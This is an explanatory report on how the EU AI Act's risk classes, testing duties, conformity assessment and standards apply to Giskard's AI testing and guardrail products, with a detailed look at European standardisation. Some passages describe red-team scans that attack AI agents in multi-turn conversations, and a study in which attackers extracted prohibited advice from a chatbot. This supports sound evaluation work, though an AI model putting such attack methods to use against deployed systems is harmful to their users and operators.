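# Giskard and the EU AI Act: compliance products, standards work and public commentary

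## Giskard and what the AI Act asks of those who build and use AI

Giskard is a French company that sells software for testing AI systems and, since May 2026, for blocking their unsafe behaviour while they run. Alex Combessie, Jean-Marie John-Mathews and Andrei Avtomonov founded it in Paris in 2021. Developers can use its free, open-source Python library to scan a model for errors, biases and security weaknesses. In 2023 the company extended the library to large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Companies can also pay for the Giskard Hub, a platform where teams run tests together, or for red teaming, in which Giskard's researchers attack a customer's system to find its failures. Giskard also publishes Phare, a benchmark that compares large language models on hallucination, bias and harmful output.

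Most public information about Giskard comes from the company itself. Giskard says the venture firm Elaia led its first funding round. In 2023 it received €3 million from the French public investment bank and the European Commission, which it planned to spend on a platform to help companies meet upcoming AI rules. The Commission, which proposed the AI Act, has therefore also funded a company that sells help with it. Tech.eu's *Meet the French startup fixing the guardrail gap holding enterprise AI back* lists Mistral, Google DeepMind, BNP Paribas, AXA and Doctolib as customers. The journalist interviewed John-Mathews, by then co-chief executive, but quoted no customers. Mistral is not an independent customer, because it is also Giskard's partner in ArGiMi, a French state-backed project to build language models for business.

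A bank, an insurer, a medical booking service and two AI developers have very different duties under the AI Act. Whether the Act requires any of them to test a system depends on the system's purpose and on whether the company counts as its provider or its deployer.

### Risk levels and roles

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It uses mechanisms from EU product-safety law. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems come next and must meet the detailed requirements of Articles 8 to 15. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine or marking synthetic images. All other systems are minimal risk. General-purpose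 AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own systems, have a separate set of rules.

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if its use appears in Annex III, a list that includes sorting CVs, scoring exams and scoring credit applicants. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety check under EU product law, as many medical devices do. A provider can exempt an Annex III system if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then write down that assessment and register the system. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

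A system's risk class under the AI Act depends much more on its use than on its technology. A bank's credit-scoring model is high-risk, while the same bank's chatbot for lost cards normally is not, even if both run on the same language model. Healthcare chatbots are harder to classify. John-Mathews told Tech.eu that they sometimes offer a diagnosis when users describe symptoms. If the provider intends that use, the system may well be a medical device and therefore high-risk.

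The amended AI Act, as published in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system in a professional activity. A bank that licenses a finished credit-scoring system is therefore a deployer, but a bank that commissions one and runs it under its own name is the provider, even if a contractor wrote the code.

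Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties than providers. They must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies, lenders that score credit applicants and some insurers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use. None of these duties requires them to test the system. But under Article 25 a deployer can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying it, or using a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants takes on all of a provider's obligations.

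The AI Act can apply to Giskard as a supplier, even though Giskard is usually neither the provider nor the deployer of the systems its customers build. Under Article 25(4), a company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt. On a plain reading, this rule covers a paid Giskard guardrail running inside a high-risk system but not Giskard's free library.

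### Who has to test

Providers of high-risk systems must test them, mainly under Article 9, to find the right measures against risk and to make sure that the systems perform consistently and meet the Act's requirements. They must test before a system reaches the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have fixed in advance. The Act does not set these thresholds, so a provider of recruitment software, for example, has to decide for itself what error rate is tolerable before it sees the results.

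Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, the provider must also have measures against poisoned training data, inputs crafted to cause errors, and attacks on confidential information. Article 15 does not separately require testing, but a provider could hardly show that it meets these requirements without it. The provider must also state the accuracy level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use.

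The other group with a testing duty, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, is very small. Article 55 obliges them to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. The law presumes systemic risk above a threshold of training computation, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) gives as 10^25 floating-point operations. Most of these providers have signed a voluntary code of practice for meeting this duty, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Article 55 could plausibly apply to two of Giskard's five named customers, Google DeepMind and Mistral. A company that only builds a chatbot on somebody else's model does not have this duty.

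That leaves most AI systems with no testing duty under the Act. There has been one partial exception since July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to ban systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals, the explanatory part of the law, list guardrails among the possible safeguards, and treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider would struggle to demonstrate this without test results.

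### From requirements to the CE mark

For a high-risk system, testing is one stage in a longer procedure. Osborne Clarke's text of the Act gives the provider roughly this order of work:

1. Build the system to the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. Besides risk management and robustness, these cover the quality of training data, automatic logging, information for deployers and human oversight. Alongside the system, the provider sets up a quality management system (Article 17), with written procedures for testing before, during and after development.
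2. Test the system against the thresholds fixed beforehand.
3. Write the technical documentation (Article 11), which has to demonstrate that the system meets each requirement. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The provider keeps the file for ten years after the system goes on the market.
4. Carry out the conformity assessment (Article 43), the procedure that shows whether the system meets the requirements.
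5. Sign the EU declaration of conformity (Article 47).
6. Affix the CE mark (Article 48) and, where the Act requires it, register the system in an EU database. The system may then go on sale.

After that, the provider has to monitor the system in use and correct it if it no longer complies. A substantially modified system has to go back to step 4. National authorities can demand proof of conformity at any time with a reasoned request.

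Test reports from a product such as Giskard's belong to steps 2 and 3 and can fill part of the technical file. They have little to do with whether the training data were representative or whether the deployer's staff can interrupt the system.

Who carries out step 4 depends on the type of system. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education and credit, the provider assesses itself by checking its quality management system and technical file against the Act. The European Commission's *Article 43* confirms that no outside body takes part. For biometrics, the eighth area, the provider may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards in full, or common specifications, which are substitute rules that the Commission can issue when standards are missing. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated.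 If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

AI in regulated products goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. The European Parliament and Council made clear in the Omnibus that a high-risk label does not by itself require an outside assessment, although manufacturers had worried that it would. If product law lets a manufacturer assess itself by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided that it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

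For most of the uses in Annex III, the company that built the system also assesses it. The Commission may extend outside assessment to these areas through a later act. Until it does, a lender's or recruiter's evidence may get no external scrutiny before the system is in use, so the quality of the provider's own tests matters more.

### What a standard gives and a tool does not

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, written at the European Commission's request, whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system which conforms to such a standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, so that the authority has to show that the system does not comply, when normally the provider would have to show that it does. The presumption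 covers only the requirements addressed by the standard, so conforming to a standard on robustness does not create a presumption of compliance on data quality.

Common specifications give the same presumption as harmonised standards, and Article 42 attaches a narrower one to certain EU cybersecurity certificates. The Commission calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards", which is accurate only for the comparison it is drawing, with codes of practice. The Omnibus recitals confirm that those codes carry no presumption. All three routes to a presumption rely on a public text or scheme that an EU institution has adopted or whose reference it has published.

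Using commercial software does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, whoever makes the software. A provider whose system passes every test in a vendor's catalogue still has the full burden of proving that the system complies. The results are evidence, possibly good evidence, but an authority may find the tests too narrow or the thresholds too lax. If a vendor builds the tests from a cited harmonised standard into its product, the presumption will come from conforming to the standard, and a provider who runs the same tests by hand will get it too. Even a recognised international standard is not enough by itself. The European Commission notes that ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known standard for managing AI in an organisation, does not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and it has asked for a new standard.

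### The dates now in force

The main high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Legislators gave two main reasons for the delay, that standards were late and that national authorities were being set up slowly. The delay is sixteen months for stand-alone high-risk systems (those in Annex III) and twelve months for those in regulated products. The dates in the adopted regulation match those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

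| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties (Article 50); the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems generating non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators on the market before August 2026 |
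| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) |

As of December 2026, the only explicit testing duty in force applies to the largest general-purpose models. The Commission can enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A bank or insurer that buys testing software today is either preparing for December 2027 or buying it for reasons unrelated to the AI Act, such as avoiding the embarrassment of a chatbot that gives bad advice.

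Some systems will remain exempt even after the later dates. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules for it start to apply, it may keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption is much more useful for a machine that stays the same for years than for the teams John-Mathews describes, who update their AI agents every week, because any update could be the significant change that ends it.

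## How Giskard turns legal requirements into tests and rules

Giskard's 2023 EU funding came through the European Innovation Council, the EU's programme for start-ups. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, Giskard was to build software that automatically tests, inspects and repairs AI models, and extend it to time series and computer vision.

CORDIS's *Quality Assurance for AI*, which covers September 2023 to June 2024, reports that Giskard completed a tool that automatically detects a model's weaknesses, added a catalogue of tests to its paid platform, and enabled its open-source library to generate synthetic data for rare cases. The company also filed two patents. None of these testing tools is specific to the AI Act. The report doesn't mention time series or computer vision, though Giskard's older documentation includes a scan for vision models.

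In 2024, Giskard offered a product built around the Act, the *AI Compliance Platform*, where companies could track the "compliance level" of all their AI projects, assign tasks to staff and control who had access. Giskard also promised that the platform would translate the Act into "actionable policies", but showed none of them. It did not explain how it calculated the compliance level, which could have been the share of tasks that staff had ticked off or the share of tests that a model had passed.

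Giskard has probably stopped selling this platform. In June 2026 its website menu listed only two products, Continuous Red Teaming and LLM Evaluation, and the September index of its documentation covers only the Hub, the open-source library and the company's research. This evidence is not conclusive, because both lists also omit Guards, which Giskard launched that spring. The Hub has some of the old platform's functions, including tasks, access roles and a log of changes.

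### From a description to a set of tests

Giskard's main method today is the scan, which both the library and the Hub offer. In the library's current version, version 3, it works roughly like this:

1. A developer connects the AI agent to the library through a short function and describes in plain language what the agent does and what it must refuse.
2. From this description, the scan generates test conversations, which Giskard calls scenarios. In some of them, each new message depends on the agent's last reply.
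3. The library sends the messages to the agent and records the replies.
4. Checks mark each conversation as passed or failed. Some are fixed rules, such as a search for a keyword. For others, a second language model judges whether the reply follows a written rule.
5. The developer saves the scenarios, including those that the agent failed, and runs them again after every change. A failure can stop a new version from going live.

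The Hub adds a security grade from A to D and can rerun tests daily, weekly or monthly. It also stores each result, sorts failures into categories and lets staff turn them into tasks.

The results depend heavily on step 1. Giskard warns that a vague description produces a vague scan. For example, a bank that forgets to mention insurance advice may get no tests of it. The judging model can also be wrong, so a careful provider would have people check a sample of its verdicts.

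The number of tests matters too. Giskard's example limits a scan to 20 scenarios. If an agent fails 5% of the time and the tests are independent, it has a 36% chance of passing all 20. A provider would need to run 59 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. Article 9 requires providers to test against thresholds set in advance, so they would also have to set a sample size that can show whether the system meets those thresholds.

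### Guards and rules written as code

A scan finds failures before release, and Giskard Guards, which the company announced on 30 April 2026, is meant to stop them during use. *Securing AI agents with Europe's first sovereign guardrail platform* (Rivera Campos and Combessie, 2026) describes Guards as software that customers install on their own servers. It inspects an agent's messages and its tool calls, the commands through which the agent acts on other software. Tech.eu adds that Giskard builds several detectors, some almost instant and others slower but better at using context. Depending on what the detectors find, Guards can block a response, notify the developers or only log the interaction.

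Customers write their rules in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, a free program that applies rules to structured data. This approach is called policy-as-code, and *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds that Open Policy Agent is a common choice for it. Before the AI agent acts, its software sends a description of the planned action to Open Policy Agent, which checks it against the rules and returns a decision.

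John-Mathews gave Tech.eu the example of a user who asks an agent to delete a draft budget. The sentence is harmless, but the user may not have the right to delete the file. An illustrative rule for this case (not one of Giskard's) could be:

```
deny if {
    input.tool == "delete_file"
    input.user.role != "admin"
}
```

The rule denies the call only if both conditions hold. If the software doesn't send the user's role, the second condition is undefined and the rule does not apply. A cautious author would therefore forbid everything by default and list what is allowed.

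Rego works well with exact facts such as roles, tool names and amounts, but it cannot determine by itself whether a reply amounts to investment advice. A rule against such advice needs a detector, and the detector's errors will carry over to the rule. Giskard argues that generic guardrails make too many errors, but its figure of 40% has appeared in two versions. Rivera Campos and Combessie write that up to 40% of blocked requests are false positives, whereas Tech.eu reports that guardrails can block up to 40% of legitimate requests. If a guardrail blocks 100 of 1,000 requests, 40 of them wrongly, then 40% of the blocked requests are false positives, but only about 4% of the legitimate requests have been blocked. Neither source gives data for the claim or an error rate for Guards.

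Guards comes with ready-made rule packs, including one for the AI Act and one for the ten main security risks of language-model applications listed by OWASP, a security non-profit. In a May 2026 session, Giskard presented the packs as a way to "ensure compliance" with the Act. The contents of the AI Act pack do not appear to be public. The launch announcement does not list its rules or the articles they cover, and the September 2026 documentation index has no entry for Guards or its packs.

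### Test results against the Act's articles

Giskard documents how its scan works, so the scan's coverage is easier to judge. The table compares the output of Giskard's current products with the requirements for high-risk systems.

| Article | What the output can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Failures found, and pass rates against the provider's thresholds | Which risks matter, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
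| 10, data | Very little; biased answers may hint at biased data | Origin, quality and representativeness of the data |
| 11, technical documentation | The test reports | System design, data, oversight measures and most of the file |
| 12, logging | Guards' logs of interactions | Whether the system records every event needed to trace its operation |
| 13, information for deployers | Accuracy figures and known weaknesses | The rest of the instructions for use |
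| 14, human oversight | Evidence that a block or an alert works | Whether people can understand, override and stop the system |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Much of the evidence for chatbots and agents | Poisoned training data, and faults outside the agent |
| 17, quality management | Records that tests ran on schedule | Responsibilities, written procedures and most of the management system |

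Giskard's tools are most useful for Article 15, where they help more with attacks than with ordinary mistakes. Version 2 of the library tested whether the model's answers stayed stable when inputs changed slightly. Version 3 has no direct equivalent and tests robustness through attacks in long conversations. The security scan also no longer has a separate category for bias. Giskard now puts stereotypes and discrimination under harmful content, so the scan can catch an offensive answer but does not measure whether a system treats one group worse than another.

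Article 12 requires a log of events in the AI system itself, but the Hub's audit log records who created, edited or deleted tests. Guards' logs are closer to what Article 12 requires, at least for the interactions that Guards inspects.

Any testing product would leave much the same gaps in the table. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) divided the Act's requirements into 11 groups and listed activities for verifying each, drawing on standards, audit manuals and research. They labelled each activity as a test, which measures how a system behaves, or a control, such as a procedure, a document or a safeguard. Of the 66 activities in their tables, 13 are tests and 53 are controls. All the activities for human oversight, quality management and record-keeping are controls.

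Giskard clearly performs one of the 13 tests, red teaming, and contributes to a few others, such as collecting evidence of performance. It doesn't test for encryption, energy use or gaps in the training data. The count is only a rough guide to the law because Buscemi and colleagues include some good practices that the Act does not require, such as an independent ethics committee. They are also trying the list on a real system that detects cyberattacks on Scania vehicles.

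### A bank with a chatbot and a credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank puts a customer chatbot into service under its own name, using another company's language model. It also builds a model that scores loan applicants. The bank is the provider of both systems, but its duties for the two are very different.

The bank's main duty for the chatbot is to tell customers that they are talking to a machine (Article 50), which it can do with a notice at the top of the chat window. Its reasons for testing the chatbot come from outside the Act, such as from data-protection and consumer law.

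Giskard's tools fit this system well. Giskard's documentation uses the example of a retail bank's support agent that must refuse to give investment or tax advice and never reveal another customer's data. The bank can scan for both kinds of failure, keep the scenarios as tests for later versions, and use Guards to block such answers once the agent is live. If the bank later let the chatbot assess applicants' creditworthiness, the chatbot would become high-risk and these test results would become evidence under Articles 9 and 15.

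The credit-scoring model is high-risk from the start, so every row of the table will apply to it from December 2027. Such a model typically takes tabular data, with one row per applicant and columns for income, debts and past payments, and returns a score. To look for bias, the bank has to compare error rates between groups. For example, among applicants who would have repaid, it can compare how often the model rejects those under 25 and those who are older.

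Giskard used to offer tools for this work. Giskard's *Tabular model scan* describes an automatic search for reliability, fairness and robustness problems in tabular models. The old library also had functions to split a dataset into slices, so that a developer could find the groups for which a model performed badly.

The current library no longer does this. Giskard's *Tabular ML, predictive NLP, and computer vision* states that the company has stopped actively developing features for these models. Version 3 has no slicing functions and no drop-in replacement for the old performance, drift and statistical tests. Messiaen and Berenstein (2026) explain in *Announcing Giskard OSS v3* that the old design, built around tables, suited conversations poorly and depended on too many other software packages. The new library can still connect to a simple classifier, so the bank could use it to test its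 credit model, but the bank would have to write the fairness and accuracy tests itself.

Guards does not help much either, because a credit score involves no conversation or tool call to inspect, unless the bank has an agent that uses the model. Giskard's current products suit the bank's chatbot but offer little for its credit-scoring model, the only one of the two that the Act requires the bank to test. They would be a better fit for high-risk systems built on language models, such as an agent that reads and ranks CVs.

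### What it takes to write the Act as code

Other groups' published attempts to turn the Act into checks give some idea of what Giskard's rule pack would need. The earliest large one is COMPL-AI, from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) starts from six ethical principles in the Act's recitals, derives technical requirements from them and the articles, and matches these requirements with existing benchmarks. The team ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' overall averages ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring highest.

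Some of these scores reflect the benchmarks' limits more than the models' behaviour. Every model got full marks for protecting personal data because the available tests could not detect memorised data in any of them. Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate way to measure explainability, and derived no technical requirement from the principle of human oversight. For the duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, they asked each model 74 questions and checked whether it denied being human. The test is useful, but a model could pass it without disclosing that it is a machine to customers who don't ask.

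In the overall average, a high score for avoiding toxic language can also offset a low one for fairness, but under the Act a system has to meet each requirement that applies to it. COMPL-AI's creators say it is not official auditing software. A Commission spokesperson, quoted by INSAIT (2024), welcomed it as "a first step".

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) came closer to what Giskard promises because they wrote their checks in Rego. They identified seven gaps between Articles 8 to 15 and the way generative AI works. For example, replacing the documents that a chatbot searches can change its answers a lot without changing the model. To address the gaps, they wrote 43 pass-or-fail criteria, some for use before release and others for the running system.

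Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which a program cannot apply, so Paul and Nandy calculate a threshold. They take the level that the provider claims in its documentation and subtract a tolerance that the provider also declares. If the result is below a minimum based on the state of the art, the minimum applies. With a claimed level of 95%, a tolerance of 3 points and a minimum of 90%, the system must pass 92% of the tests. If the provider claims 85% with the same tolerance, the result is 82%, so the 90% minimum applies. Providers can therefore make the test easier by claiming less, but only down to the minimum, which somebody has to choose while no harmonised standard sets one.

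Testing for bias requires even more choices. Paul and Nandy vary the customer's apparent age, income, origin or gender and compare eight features of the answers, such as how cautious the advice is. A system passes if none of the differences is statistically significant. But small samples rarely produce significant differences, so a provider could pass more easily by running fewer tests. A sound rule would also set the sample size and the largest difference allowed.

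Paul and Nandy tried the criteria on two company systems, an advisory chatbot and a generator of marketing texts. The code found all 12 problems that experts had found in a manual audit. For the chatbot, it took 18 hours of work, including 14 hours for people to review flagged failures, compared with 72 hours for the manual audit. One problem was that the chatbot's rate of false answers had risen from 3.2% to 7.1% over six weeks as the company updated its documents. Another was that attackers got prohibited advice in 8% of attempts.

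These results are promising, but they cover only two systems, and the checks follow the researchers' own reading of the Act. They treated the chatbot as high-risk under the creditworthiness category, although they describe it only as giving regulated advice, which would not be enough to put it there. The code takes the risk class as given. Paul and Nandy write that "a passing pipeline certifies only the criteria encoded", and these leave out quality management, the conformity assessment and registration.

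The same applies to any rule pack, including Giskard's. To judge one, a buyer needs to see each rule, the article it is based on, its threshold and the reason for that threshold, plus a list of what the pack omits. A pack that works only while a system is running will omit a lot. In Paul and Nandy's design, 14 of the 43 criteria apply at that stage, and they cover human oversight and logging. The other 29 cover matters such as data, risk management and robustness, which the provider has to deal with before release.

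## Giskard's part in French and European AI standardisation

The AI Act leaves most of the detail that a rule pack needs, such as metrics and test methods, to harmonised standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these in a joint committee called JTC 21. According to CEN-CENELEC, the committee's five working groups include more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. A company can take part only through its national standards body, which in France is AFNOR.

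### From AFNOR to the Official Journal

A French company first joins AFNOR's AI committee, usually for a fee. The committee discusses the European drafts and agrees on a French position. AFNOR can also send the company's staff to JTC 21 as experts.

*Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, explains that these two roles give a company different kinds of influence. Experts in the working groups write the text and speak for themselves and their employers. In the full committee, national delegations take the strategic decisions and vote, and the head of a delegation has to defend the position agreed at home. A company that sits only on AFNOR's committee can therefore shape the French vote but doesn't write the text.

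When a working group has finished a draft, the national bodies open it to public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national body, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes with a JTC 21 task group. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies vote on the final text. The European Commission then decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal, and only a citation creates the presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and national governments can object afterwards, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

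EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to get from public enquiry to citation. Its enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records its adoption on 12 July and its citation on 14 October. At that pace, a draft whose enquiry closes after mid-March 2027 would be cited too late for 2 December 2027, when the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems start to apply.

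A dispute over the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, had delayed the start of work on EN 18286 by more than a year. A committee member told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies had pushed to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act. Other experts objected that it deals with an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products. The Commission also objected, partly because "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, not to people's health, safety and rights.

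### The drafts that concern testing

EN 18286 is of little direct benefit to a testing company. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. It deals more with how a provider organises its work, including its testing, than with how often a particular chatbot is allowed to fail.

*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standardisation portal, Portail Qualité, lists the other main standards as all unfinished in July 2026. The Commission does not appear to have cited any of them since. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

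| Standard | Latest known stage | Connection with testing |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Cited in October 2026 | Indirect: how a provider organises its tests |
| prEN 18228, risk management | In development, July 2026 | Likely, since Article 9 requires tests to find the right measures against risk |
| prEN 18229, trustworthiness: logging, transparency and human oversight | In development, July 2026 | Small |
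| Trustworthiness: accuracy and robustness | Enquiry planned for February 2026; not on the July list | Direct |
| prEN 18283, bias | In development, July 2026 | Direct: measures and requirements for assessing bias |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | In development, July 2026 | Likely, since Article 15 requires resistance to attacks |
| ISO/IEC 23282, evaluation of language systems | In development, July 2026 | Direct: how to choose and interpret metrics for the quality of results |

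The accuracy and robustness standard matters most to Giskard, and its status is the hardest to establish. In December 2025, JTC 21 planned to split the trustworthiness standard into two parts, the second on accuracy and robustness. The July list shows three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The list covers only major projects, so JTC 21 may have moved accuracy and robustness into a separate, unlisted document.

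The Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft in 2025 and listed improvements it would need before it could give a presumption of conformity. The drafting team then began a comprehensive rewrite. Most of the standards specifying what a provider should test, and how, were therefore still missing when Giskard launched its rule pack for the AI Act in spring 2026.

### What is on record about Giskard

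Giskard has argued for AI standards since its first year. In *How did the idea of Giskard emerge?*, Combessie (2021) compared AI with fields he had trained or worked in, where engineers double-check bridge calculations, auditors verify company accounts, and senior developers review code. He asked why AI had no established quality standards and said they were coming, naming ISO 42001 and the French testing laboratory LNE. The post does not mention AFNOR or any plan to help write a standard.

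The claim to a formal role comes from the EU funding record on CORDIS, which describes Giskard "as a member of AFNOR" and, in the same sentence, gives its goal of becoming the leading European software provider for AI Act preparation. The wording reads like a funding application, so Giskard probably supplied it. The record does not show when the company joined or whether it sat on the AI committee. AFNOR's work covers far more than AI, so membership does not prove a seat on that committee, let alone one in JTC 21.

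No readily available public record seems to name a Giskard delegate, a working group it joined, or a draft or comment it wrote. This is weak evidence that Giskard did nothing, because JTC 21 does not publish its members and its working documents are confidential. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, AFNOR does publish the membership of its AI committee. A customer could look for Giskard there, and could also ask the company who its delegate was and which drafts that person worked on.

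Other organisations' roles are easier to verify:

- Marta Janczarski of Microsoft edited ISO/IEC 42001 and then became JTC 21's editor for the same subject, as Corporate Europe Observatory reports. A name, an employer and a document are all on record.
- SaferAI, a non-profit, attended JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 as part of the national delegations, according to ETUC. This confirms that it took part, though not what it contributed.
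- ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

Giskard's membership claim is much less specific than any of these. It is evidence that Giskard belonged to the French standards body when it applied for EU funding, but not that the company helped write the standards behind the Act.

### The attempt to bring startups in

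French startups had few ways to take part in AI standards work when Giskard was founded. In late 2021, AFNOR, the startup association France Digitale and the French government's investment secretariat announced a partnership to involve more of them. Very few startups had sat in the standards bodies until then, according to ActuIA, a French AI news site. The partnership gave France Digitale, whose network included over 1,800 startups and investors, a place in AFNOR's AI committee and then in the European and international ones. The partners also planned to publish work on what small technology companies needed from standards and regulation. The French government had separately committed €1.2 million to AI standardisation, with AFNOR in charge.

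The partnership gave the seat to the association, so a startup could be represented without sending anyone. Giskard was the kind of company the partners wanted to reach, but nothing in ActuIA's account indicates that it was involved.

AFNOR then ran a series of online workshops with the association Hub France IA. Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l’IA* counts 251 attendances at nine sessions between October 2022 and April 2023, though the same person may have attended several. AI providers worried about the price of standards and the cost of applying them, which they thought small companies could hardly bear. Startups and other small firms had also not assigned staff to follow the new rules.

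Taking part in drafting costs even more. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and one person from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. According to a slide in a trade union presentation at a January 2026 seminar, published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. Small firms have one strong representative in Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But a start-up with specialist knowledge of, say, attacks on chatbots still has to find the time to send somebody if it wants its own methods discussed.

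### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that these costs leave the drafting to big companies. It identified 143 people involved in JTC 21, by their own account or that of others. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities or think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

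The researchers found most of these people by searching LinkedIn for the committee's name, and they could not confirm every membership. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200 at the time, so the sample was large but incomplete. Consultants may be more likely to mention their membership, because advertising it can win them clients. This casts doubt on Corporate Europe Observatory's view that there is no reason to suspect a bias in who reports their membership.

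The group's figures for AFNOR are more reliable because they use AFNOR's published membership. More than half of the AI committee came from industry, with several people each from Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM. Academics and researchers made up 18% and civil society 4%. Even if Giskard's claim to a seat were confirmed, it would be one member among many. An officer of a national AI committee, in a country the investigation does not name, said that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote standards.

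A multinational can also join the standards body of every country where it has a branch, which a start-up with offices only in France cannot do. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. A former representative of the European consumer organisation BEUC also recalled colleagues from one company supporting each other through different delegations.

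Corporate Europe Observatory is especially concerned about secrecy because these standards will affect people's rights. It cites the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observed that the EU had not previously used harmonised standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names or employers of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts what members may reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the code as a general ban on disclosing identities and affiliations, but in the fuller version that the European Commission quotes, the ban applies only when members use information from outside the official minutes without consent. Even the narrower ban does not help outsiders find out whom an expert works for.

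In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, and to make consultants name their clients.

The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the results. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because these would exclude any company that provides AI systems. This is a strong objection to those rules, since a JTC 21 without AI developers would struggle to write workable tests, and the Commission has already blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. But the committee could keep its industry experts and still publish who employs them. The Commission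 responded that it did not hold the affiliations, and that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

The Commission has given two different accounts of the balance of interests. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still made up the majority of participants. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a JTC 21 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ because some independents are consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory groups with business. The Commission gives no response rate for the survey, and outsiders cannot check the results because they are on a platform that requires a login.

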